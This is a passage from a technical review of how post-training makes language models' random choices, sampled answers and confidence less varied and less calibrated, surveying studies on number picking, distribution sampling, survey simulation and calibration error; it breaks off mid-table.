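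When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models used the numbers more evenly but avoided repeats. Their most common result was no repeats at all, which a fair process would produce about once in 650 attempts. The base model most often had three repeats, as a fair process would. Using numbers evenly overall therefore doesn't show that a model chooses each one independently.

Predictability is a disadvantage in games. In rock paper scissors, each model played against a program that used the model's approximate next-move probabilities to counter its most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's tuned version won 17% and lost 67%.

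### Computing every number's probability

Sampling is an imprecise way to measure a nearly even distribution. With 100 draws from a uniform distribution over 30 numbers, chance alone produces an average total variation distance of about 0.22 from equal shares. More than half of the base models that Ansari measured are closer to equal shares than that. Ansari avoids sampling error by computing the probability of every number from 1 to *N*, for 18 lines of open models with up to 8 billion parameters and for five values of *N* between 5 and 100.

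Each number's probability includes a stop factor, the probability that the model stops after writing it. Ansari counts end-of-text tokens, end-of-turn markers and newlines as stopping. Newlines need to be included because base models usually end an answer with one, but this may also count some chat replies as stopped when they would have continued on the next line.

The probabilities of the *N* numbers add up to less than 1, because a model may begin with "Sure" or fail to follow the request. Ansari divides each probability by their sum to get that number's share of the valid answers, and leaves out models for which the sum is below 0.10. The base version of Mistral-7B, for example, has the most even shares of all, but it gives a bare number only 2.7% of the time. To check the method, Ansari also drew 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B. Its most probable number, 15, had a computed share of 0.579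 and a sampled share of 0.587.

In 15 model lines, both the base and the tuned version passed this threshold. At *N* = 30, the tuned version's choices were less even than the base version's in all 15. The table shows five of these lines, with each version's total variation distance from equal shares, the number with the largest share, and that share.

| Model | Base distance | Tuned distance | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
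|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 (0.060) | 17 (1.000) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 (0.178) | 15 (0.993) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 (0.199) | 17 (0.957) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 (0.045) | 17 (0.190) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 (0.057) | 17 (0.070) |

The largest possible distance from an even distribution over 30 numbers is 0.967, so gemma-3-4b is about as concentrated as a model can be. OLMo-2-7B had the most even base version of the 15, and its distance after post-training was a little over half the maximum. SmolLM2-1.7B changed least. Eight of the 15 pairs are Qwen models and only five developers made all 15, so the 15-to-0 result is weaker evidence than 15 independent comparisons would be. Still, all five developers' recipes made the distribution less even.

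### Which numbers gain and lose probability

The probability of 17 rose in 10 of the 15 pairs and fell in the other 5. Ansari also measured tuned models in two prompt formats, giving 33 combinations of model and format for each range. The most common favourite was 3 for the range 1 to 5 (30 of the 33 combinations) and 7 for 1 to 10 (28). Agreement was much weaker for longer ranges, where the most common favourite was 17 for 1 to 30 (14 combinations) and 42 for 1 to 100 (13).

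Forbidding a model's most common answer doesn't make it choose evenly among the rest. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model gave 42 in 78% of calls and, when told not to pick 42, gave 37 in 52%.

Tuned models are more alike in which numbers they avoid. Base models already gave the first and last numbers of the range only 0.30 to 0.60 times the probability of an average number in between. In tuned models, that ratio fell below 0.001. The change was even clearer for multiples of 10. In the range 1 to 100, excluding 100, base models gave them 0.92 times an equal share, while tuned models gave them almost no probability. Other multiples of 5 fell from 1.10 to 0.16 times an equal share.

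A preference for odd numbers is harder to measure, because multiples of 10 are even and a model that avoids them appears to prefer odd numbers. Ansari removed multiples of 5, the endpoints and each model's favourite number before comparing odd and even numbers. For 1 to 100, tuned models then gave odd numbers about twice the probability of even ones, while base models gave them 1.16 times the probability. For shorter ranges, the preference was not consistent across tuned models.

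The models' choices partly resemble people's. Ansari compares them with results from the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who pooled the answers of 1,770 people asked for a number from 0 to 9 and found that 28.4% chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people want an answer that looks spontaneous, so they reject the endpoints, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3. Tuned models also avoid endpoints and, when choosing from 1 to 100, favour odd numbers, but they hardly avoid midpoints.

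That account doesn't cover the avoidance of round numbers, which Ansari treats as having no counterpart in the human research. However, a YouTube channel's survey of about 200,000 people, mentioned in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025), provides some informal evidence of one. Multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. The models may therefore have learned a human habit from post-training data, but nobody has traced the avoidance to particular training examples.

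### Whether tuning only sharpens existing preferences

A simple explanation would be that post-training raises the base distribution to a power, which enlarges existing small preferences. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured in preference data would have this effect. Such sharpening would also explain why the models rarely choose endpoints. If the base model is 0.32 times as likely to choose an endpoint as an average number, raising that ratio to the eighth power reduces it to about 0.0001.

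It fits the shortest ranges too. In most cases, base models already chose 3 most often from 1 to 5, and 7 most often from 1 to 10. West and Potts found that their base model also chose 7 most often in the range they tested.

But raising the probabilities to a power above 1 never changes their order, so the most likely answer should stay the same. For numbers between 1 and 30, it changed in 12 of Ansari's 15 pairs of base and tuned models. In gemma-3-4b, it changed from 5 to 17, even though 17 was only about half as likely as 5 in the base version. In Qwen3-1.7B, 17 was the most likely answer in the base version but had a probability of 0.0004 in the tuned version.

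Sharpening the distribution at each token, as a lower temperature does, can change which complete answer is most probable, so it needs a separate test. Gemma and Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time. Eleven of the numbers from 1 to 30 begin with 1 and eleven begin with 2, so a lower temperature could favour those first digits and make another number more probable than 5. The change in gemma-3-4b therefore doesn't rule out this kind of sharpening.

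Qwen3-1.7B provides better evidence because its most common answer changed from 17 before tuning to 15 after, and both numbers begin with the same digit. If we ignore small differences in the probability of stopping after each number, the base version must have made 7 more probable than 5 after a 1. A lower temperature would have widened that gap, but tuning reversed it. Qwen2.5-1.5B's most common answer similarly changed from 17 to 14.

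Neither kind of sharpening easily explains why post-trained models avoid round numbers. Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as they would if every number were equally likely, so there was no general avoidance for sharpening to increase.

Researchers have also tried to undo the change by raising the temperature. If tuning only lowered the effective temperature, raising it should restore the base distribution. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, text-davinci-002 was asked "are bugs real?" and nearly always replied that there was no one answer. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 soon produced nonsense.

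West and Potts tested this more systematically on the 8-billion-parameter models. For each tuned version, they tried temperatures up to 3 and chose the lowest at which its next-token entropy matched or exceeded the base model's. The numbers the tuned models generated were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

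SFT may introduce a mild preference for one answer, which RLHF then sharpens. Testing this would require measuring which answer the SFT model gives most often.

### Prompt format and the limits of paired comparison

All of these comparisons prompt base models differently from chat models. This weakness is hard to avoid because a base model continues text and may not treat an instruction as a request. Ansari gave base models two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, followed by the real question. Tuned models received the question in their usual chat format, with their reply already begun as "Answer: ". Both versions therefore produce a number at the same point, but the surrounding text still differs. West and Potts also used different formats, and Meta's tuned model received an extra line describing it as an expert at following instructions.

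Prompt format alone can affect output diversity. *The Price of Format* (2025) kept the models and their SFT data fixed and changed only the prompt. A full chat template produced less diverse output than a minimal prompt at every Qwen3 size tested.

In Ansari's figures, the tuned Qwen3-1.7B's most likely answer was 15, with a probability of 0.993, when its reply had already been started for it, but 12, with a probability of 0.807, in the ordinary chat format. A model's most likely answer can thus change without any training, which weakens the test of sharpening. Perhaps the base version's most likely answer would also have changed from 17 in the chat format.

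The evidence for the concentration itself is stronger, because this model's output distribution was highly concentrated in both formats, and gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of at least 0.997 in both. The cleanest test would give both versions identical text and check that each still produces a number.

Paired comparison rules out many explanations for a difference between two models' outputs. The models in a pair share an architecture, a tokenizer and their pretraining, so if the prompt didn't cause the difference, something the developer did after pretraining must have. The comparison can't identify which stage or dataset was responsible, or show how the network produces its choice. Showing how requires interventions such as the neuron edits in *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026).

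### Language and the number of options

Translating a request for a number often changes a model's answers substantially, which suggests that the model has no single fixed preference among numbers. Coronado-Blázquez sampled six tuned models 75,600 times in seven languages. Asked for a number from 1 to 10 at a temperature of 2, Google's Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in all English replies, 80% of Russian ones, 57% of French ones and 34% of Japanese ones. Llama 3.1 8B most often chose 8 in Chinese and Russian.

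One of the six, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning covered dice, the digits of π and Python code that the model could not run. Its answers were somewhat more varied than those of most other models but still far from evenly distributed, and they often differed from the number reached in the reasoning.

More recent chatbots' choices also vary with the language used. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven deployed models with 50 replies per question, a temperature of 1 and reasoning switched off. In simulated coin flips, GPT 5.1 gave heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave heads 32% of the time in English, 74% in Chinese, 46% in French and 28% in Spanish. A fair coin gives between 36% and 64% heads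 in about 97% of runs of 50 flips. Of Qwen's four results, only the French one falls in that range. These models have no public base versions, so the figures don't show what post-training changed.

Having more options doesn't reliably make a model choose more evenly. The largest possible distance from equal shares grows with the number of options, so Ansari divided each distance by the maximum for that number. For tuned models, the typical result stayed between 0.74 and 0.85 as the number of options rose from 5 to 100, with no steady trend. For base models, it stayed between 0.20 and 0.24.

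Zheng and colleagues tested models on coin flips and on questions with 4, 9, 21 and 10,000 options. When the four options were empty, most models preferred the one labelled C. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same cell of a nine-cell grid in 49 of 50 English replies, but in Chinese it picked a different cell 35 times. When asked for a whole number from −10 to 10, it gave the same one every time in both languages, while answers from Qwen 3.6 Plus and Doubao Seed 1.6 varied much more.

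Zheng and colleagues report that most models choose almost evenly among the 10,000 four-digit PINs, and conclude that a very large set of options can partly solve the problem. But their formula can't produce the scores behind this claim, which range from 0.87 to 0.99. The formula divides the entropy of the replies by the largest possible entropy, ln 10,000. Fifty replies have an entropy of at most ln 50, even if they are all different, so no score can exceed about 0.42.

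Fifty different PINs would also be weak evidence of an even choice, because a model that used only 1,000 PINs would be expected to produce only about one repeat in 50 replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept returning the same PIN, so its choices were far from even.

### Effects of truncation and rounding

Ansari also measured how much the sampler adds to the concentration in the open models by applying top-p truncation at 0.95 to the computed distributions. At a temperature of 1, truncation increased the total variation distance by a median of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.082. A small effect is expected because this setting removes at most 5% of the probability at each token.

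Truncation can matter more when a model rarely gives a valid answer. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3-0.6B replied with a bare number only about 15% of the time in the ordinary chat format, so removing 5% of all probability could remove a third of the probability on numbers. Truncation raised the share of its most likely number from 0.579 to 0.799 and reduced the number of possible answers from 30 to 5.

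On a second computer, with the same model, prompt and settings, truncation left 11 possible answers and raised the top answer's share only to 0.683. Ansari had run many of the models on two machines that store numbers in different 16-bit formats. The Nvidia graphics card used bfloat16, which represents values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. The Mac used float16, which has steps of about 0.016 in that range. Logits of 20.04 and 20.00 would both become 20 in bfloat16 but remain distinct in float16. Such differences barely affect the probabilities at a temperature of 1, but they can change which tokens survive truncation or which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

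When two answers are nearly tied and their order reverses, greedy decoding gives a completely different answer. The two machines gave the same greedy answer in 117 of 125 comparisons. Their distributions were identical in most comparisons, and the largest total variation distance between them was 1. In the 3,715 comparisons that involved sampling, the machines agreed on the favourite number 96.2% of the time, and least often at the lowest temperature, 0.1. A model's most probable answer can therefore depend on the computer when two answers are almost equally likely. The choice of computer can't explain a case like gemma-3-4b, where one number has nearly all the probability.

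## Describing a distribution compared with sampling from it

When a prompt only asks for a random number, a model has to infer that every number should be equally likely. Stating the probabilities removes that step, but models still don't sample correctly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, giving one answer per call. In 200 calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the correct probabilities in a single call.

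The stated probabilities affected which answer GPT-4o gave, but it did not sample in proportion to them. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities, it answered B all 200 times. When they asked for 1 and 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the forbidden numbers but always answered 1.

### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five targets: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 choice, and two uneven choices among five options. They measured error as the total variation distance between the distribution of the model's answers and the target. A model that always gave a most probable option would have an error of 0.3 on the 70/30 target and a mean error of 0.54 across all five targets.

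| Prompt | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's past errors, then the target | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions, then the target | 0.48 |
| Error report that refers to "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Explicit warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
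| Written sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| List of 20 answers in one reply | 0.03 |
| Probabilities only, with software making the draws | 0.03 |

None of the eight prompts that asked for a single answer did much better than always giving the favourite. Silent reasoning reduced the error on the fair coin to 0.11 but left the 70/30 error at 0.30. The warning about mode collapse reduced the 70/30 error to 0.125, but on one five-option target it raised the error from 0.60 to 0.78, which is worse than always giving a most probable option. A prompt can make a model give its favourite answer less often without bringing the proportions closer to the target.

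### Why a sampling algorithm needs outside randomness

The written algorithm in the table is standard. For the 70/30 target, the model picks a number *u* between 0 and 1 and answers A if *u* is below 0.7. If every value of *u* is equally likely, A comes up 70% of the time. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in all 200 replies, but its values of *u* all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the rule always gave A. On two of the five-option targets, its answer followed from the *u* it had written in only 37.5% and 20% of replies.

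The algorithm is supposed to replace the model's own ability to sample from a distribution, but it fails because the model needs that ability to generate *u*. Replies to the same prompt differ because the sampler picks different tokens, so the digits of *u* can vary freely only if the model spreads its probability evenly over them.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models random numbers from an outside source. With these, models with at least 8 billion parameters passed statistical tests for an even choice among ten digits and for a bell curve. The 4-billion-parameter model passed only the digit test, and smaller models passed neither. One reply chose among seven colours by multiplying the supplied number, 0.639, by 7, rounding down to 4 and taking the fifth colour, counting from zero. The bias returned when models had to generate their own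 starting number for a random-number algorithm.

The problem can persist even when a model runs code. Google's Gemini models wrote suitable Python, but the environment that ran it seems to have started from the same random state each time, so the answers repeated. An instruction to seed the random number generator, for example from the current time, fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow it.

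Jang and colleagues attribute the failure to poor calibration rather than a lack of randomness, since the sampler already supplies randomness. Gu and colleagues attribute it to difficulty generating random numbers. The two explanations are compatible because the sampler can produce varied answers only if the model's output distribution is spread out, whereas a random number supplied from outside the model allows varied answers without that spread.

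### Why a higher temperature is not enough

At temperature *T*, two tokens whose logits differ by Δ have odds of

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{\Delta/T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{\Delta}{\ln(p_A/p_B)}$$

If the log-probabilities of two options differ by 14 nats (units of natural logarithm), sampling them at odds of 0.7 to 0.3 requires a temperature of about 16.5. This is 14 divided by 0.85, the natural logarithm of those odds. OpenAI's interface allows a temperature of at most 2, at which the odds are still e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1.

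Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats for the 70/30 request. The gap was 6.5 nats without the instruction about probabilities, so stating the distribution made the output more concentrated. The temperature needed to match the target also varies between targets. By the same formula, it is about 7 for a three-way target with a gap of 3.75 nats and at least 56 for a five-way target with a gap of at least 16. For a 50/50 target, no finite temperature works unless the two logits are already equal.

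A temperature of 17 would also affect every other token in the vocabulary. If 50,000 irrelevant tokens each have a logit 30 below A's, then at that temperature each has 17% of A's weight, and together they outweigh A by more than 8,000 to 1. A developer could restrict the sampler to A and B, but would still have to set a different temperature for each target.

Gu and colleagues varied the temperature, top-p and top-k settings for Qwen3 models and found no settings that passed their tests. Temperatures between 2.5 and 10 produced many badly formatted replies and extreme numbers.

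### Testing whether post-training is responsible

Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned models on the same five targets and found that mean error rose with tuning, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The tuned Qwen model had exactly the errors of a model that always gives a most probable option. The one clear exception was Llama on the 70/30 target, where tuning reduced error from 0.15 to 0.02. The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three failed on both uneven five-option targets.

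Mistral's public description mentions SFT but no RLHF, so RLHF isn't necessary for the increase. In OLMo-2, the error rose at each released stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage starts from the result of the previous one, so these figures don't show how applying DPO or RLVR directly to the base model would have affected the error.

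Additional training alone does not necessarily make sampling worse. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens, without instruction data. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203 and far below the instruction-tuned version's 0.540.

Prompt format was still a possible explanation, since the base models saw three worked examples and the tuned models saw an ordinary chat request. To test it, Jang and colleagues kept the base-style prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added a fraction α of the difference back to the base model:

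$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 goes past the tuned model in the same direction. The table shows the mean error at each value.

| Model pair | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
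| Qwen2.5, base to instruct | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The average probability of the top answer also rose, from 0.59 to 0.95 for Qwen over the full range. Since every model received the same text, the weight change must have caused the increase. The prompt format accounted for about a quarter of the tuned Qwen model's original gap from the base model, as its error was 0.540 in its chat format and 0.459 with the base-style prompt. For OLMo-2's SFT version, the format made almost no difference.

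The studies of random numbers lacked this comparison with identical prompts. But it tests the weight change only as a whole, so it can't show which training examples or which parts of the network matter. Both model pairs are also small, at about 7 billion parameters.

### Estimating how people answer surveys

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a survey question, and repeat this for many invented people. Real people who share an age, income and party still disagree, so the method depends on the model's answers varying too. Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, using 100 invented people and 100 Pew Research Center questions with five-point answer scales. They also repeated 100 combinations of a person and a question 50 times each, and in 57 of them the model gave the same answer every time.

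The pooled answers had a mean error of 0.46 against Pew's results. When the researchers asked once per question for the distribution of answers in the population, with no invented people, the error was 0.22. Personas copied from the demographics of each question's actual respondents gave an error of 0.48, so poorly chosen personas don't explain the difference. Describing also had a lower error than sampling on three small open models. On the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the error was 0.34 for describing and 0.49 for sampling.

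A simulation may need an answer from each person, which a population estimate doesn't provide. For such cases, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description from call to call. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls. In a test on 13 questions, changing only the order gave 60% of the improvement and changing only the phrasing gave 56%, while changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words together gave 13%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave about 15%.

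A lower error alone doesn't show that the variation is realistic, because any added spread would bring a highly concentrated distribution closer to a varied one. The political differences are better evidence. With varied prompts, the gap between Democratic and Republican personas had the same direction as in Pew's data on 76% of the 25 comparable questions, up from 64%, and its correlation with the gap in Pew's data rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The variation therefore carries some information about people, though the gain is uncertain with so few questions.

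### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling applies the same idea to open-ended writing. Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed the typicality-bias explanation of concentration, ask a model to give five responses to a request and state the probability of each. The prompt can also ask for unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10. They reason that a concentrated model gives the most typical reply to any request, so it answers "tell me a joke" with one familiar joke but answers a request for a distribution of jokes with a varied set.

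Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes with 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of direct requests. Larger models benefited more and lost less quality. After DPO, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity on poems with verbalized sampling, compared with 23.8% with direct requests.

How much the probabilities add to a plain list is less clear. Human raters scored the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4:

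| Task | One answer per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from also asking for probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with a request for many answers alone and 87.2% with a request for both answers and probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage was 92.4% without the request for probabilities and 93.8% with it.

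The items in a list also aren't independent draws. In Jang and colleagues' study, the lists for a uniform choice from 1 to 5 contained exactly equal numbers of each option, whereas 200 independent draws would have an average error of about 0.06. GPT-4o tended to alternate heads and tails, and it put the items in nearly the same order in every list. When the researchers asked for a "list" of one answer, the errors returned to between 0.30 and 0.60. A user who needs one random answer is better off having software pick randomly from the list, because the first item may be the same every time.

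Lists work less well for more complicated targets. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers in one reply from each of 15 distributions, including bell curves and several with rare extreme values. The median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions, and the best passed on 40%. When each number was requested in a separate call, 10 of the 11 models passed on none.

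### Rejection sampling for coin flips

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) combined outside randomness with a model's own decisions in *Flipping Against All Odds*. Ordinary rejection sampling draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards some of the draws so that the rest follow the target distribution. To get a 1 with probability 0.7 from a fair coin, the sampler accepts every 1 and accepts a 0 with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Of 100 flips, about 50 ones and 21 zeros remain, and 50/71 is about 0.7. In the verbalized version, software flips the fair coin, and the language model reads the target, the coin's probabilities and the result, then decides whether to accept the result.

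The researchers tested every target probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 100 accepted flips for each, and added up the 101 errors. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average total over four phrasings of the target fell from 19.81 with direct requests to 6.08 with the method. Always giving the more probable result would score 25, and a perfect sampler would score about 3 because 100 flips rarely match the target exactly. The method also reduced the error for the other three models tested.

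This improvement is surprising because accepting a 0 with probability 0.43 is itself a biased coin flip, but mistakes in that decision matter less than mistakes in a direct answer. If the model accepted every result, the output would be a fair coin, with an error of 0.2 on the 70/30 target. If it rejected every 0, the output would always be 1, with an error of 0.3, the same as always answering 1 directly. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues prove a more general bound on the error. The bound shrinks as the target gets closer to a fair coin and as the model's decisions become more accurate.

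The prompt itself accounts for part of the gain. With the proposed result fixed at 1, which removes the outside randomness, the total error was 11.86. The model usually miscalculated the acceptance probability in that test, but telling it how to do the calculation correctly raised the error to 18.45. Nobody has explained why the incorrect calculation worked better. The method is more useful as evidence about which step fails than as a practical tool, since software that can flip a fair coin can also flip a 70/30 one.

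### Newer models and reasoning

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results could be out of date. Jang and colleagues repeated the plain request with five other models and found that the problem was worse in some than in others. Mean error over the five targets was 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. But all five models produced lists with an error of at most 0.05 on every target.

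Gu and colleagues asked newer Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Against an even choice, an attacker succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker using the best strategy would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, because those last two models each left one server almost entirely uninspected. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the models that mostly failed with separate calls in Zhao and colleagues' study. None of these studies covers the newest models of late 2026.

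Reasoning before the answer helps somewhat but doesn't solve the problem. Qwen3 models failed Gu and colleagues' tests with reasoning on and did worse with it off, giving only 42 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues found that longer reasoning slightly improved Llama-3.1's coin flips but did not consistently help GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen2.5.

### Preserved knowledge or an easier task

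Jang and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves a model's knowledge of the distribution intact but damages its ability to sample from it. Their tests with artificial targets can't establish this, because the prompt states the probabilities and a model only has to copy two numbers to describe a 70/30 choice. Describing also has a single correct reply, so a model with a very concentrated output distribution can do it perfectly. To sample correctly, the model has to give the answers themselves probabilities that match the target. Jang and colleagues accept that describing is easier and regard the difference as their main point, since survey simulations rely on sampling.

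The survey results are better evidence of knowledge, because the prompt didn't contain Pew's figures. But the descriptions were off by 0.22, and a model may have memorized some of the results because Pew publishes them. Zhang and colleagues' test with US states has similar strengths and limits. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 states, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12). When asked for one state at a time, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. The model could have inferred the frequencies from the states' populations, so the match doesn't prove that it retained the base model's distribution.

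Xiao, Zenn and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could recognize a distribution. They gave it sets of 100 coin flips generated by software and asked whether each set came from a coin with a given probability. The model reliably rejected wrong probabilities, but it often failed to match its own flips to the target probability. This suggests that it could judge proportions it could not produce.

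Models also have some control over how concentrated their answers are. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* gave open models two options with no correct answer and told them to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models changed their entropy as requested, and more explicit instructions worked better. The paper also identified a direction in the models' activations, and adjusting it changed the entropy even without the instruction. This shows that the weights don't completely fix concentration, but making an answer more or less certain is much easier than matching a specified split such as 70/30.

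If a model already has the necessary knowledge, a little training should make it usable. *Training Language Models for Controlled Stochasticity* describes fine-tuning 12 models to produce single numbers from stated mathematical distributions. The models improved on six kinds of distribution left out of the training, and also on questions with no numbers. Qwen3-14B's probability of naming Wednesday as a random weekday fell from about 80% to about 40%. The four cities that Gemma-3-27B named most often before training went from 74% of its answers to between 15% and 24%, depending on the training method. The training contained no weekdays or cities, so the models must already have had the alternatives. However, Wednesday's 40% is still far above an equal share of one in seven, and scores on a set of school maths problems fell.

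These results make it likely that tuned models retain information about answers they rarely give. They don't show whether that information is the base model's original distribution. Testing this would require comparing a tuned model's description of the distribution with its base model's answer probabilities, on questions where the prompt doesn't state the distribution.

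## Whether answer probabilities match accuracy

When questions have one correct answer, researchers can check whether a model's probabilities match its accuracy. About 70% of the answers that a model gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. Base models come close to this on many kinds of question. Post-training usually makes models overconfident, because it raises the probability of their most likely answers more than it raises the accuracy of those answers.

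### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and we group its answers by the probability it gave them.

| Probability given | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across the groups, weighted by the number of questions in each. Here it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12. Papers differ in how they form the groups and in whether they count only the top answer or every option, so their ECE figures aren't directly comparable.

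A model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones. This model gets 69 questions right, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every answer a probability of 0.69. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.64 for the table and would be 0.5 if every probability were the same.

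In a multiple-choice test, the probability of each answer is the next-token probability of its letter. Free-form replies can express the same answer in many ways, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. For maths they compared the final answers directly, and for trivia a second language model judged which replies meant the same thing. The model's semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. For example, if the question is which prime minister followed Arthur Balfour, and 35 of the 50 replies say Henry Campbell-Bannerman, 10 say Herbert Asquith and 5 say David Lloyd George, the confidence is 0.70 and the answer counts as correct.

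*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes that share, which is only an estimate, from the true probability of the most probable meaning. The estimate tends to be too high because picking the largest group favours whichever answer came up too often by chance. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the larger group in 50 replies has an average share of 0.56.

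Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning* that paraphrases of one question can produce very different answer distributions. When they spread a fixed number of samples over several paraphrases, their uncertainty estimates better separated right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy did not fall.

### Post-training and the temperature repair

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest of Anthropic's base models, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. Versions trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) also rose during post-training, from 0.007 to 0.074 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice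 test covering 57 subjects.

If a single temperature corrects the probabilities, the differences between logits must have been about 2.5 times too large across most questions. RLHF had done something close to raising a calibrated distribution to the power 2.5 and renormalizing, which turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.73 and 0.27, and 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.996 and 0.004. The relative sizes of the gaps between logits still help identify which answers are doubtful. The typicality bias described earlier would produce this kind of change.

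The repair is weaker evidence about individual questions, because calibration is an average over many of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single temperature also can't correct miscalibration that varies by subject. If a model is overconfident about law and underconfident about chemistry, any change in temperature improves calibration on one and worsens it on the other. Kadavath and colleagues described their test as a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

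Neither result separated the effects of training and the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two for six open models on MMLU by also giving each tuned model the base model's plain prompt. The table shows the ECE over all four answer options.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base to tuned chat |
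|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% to 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% to 79% |
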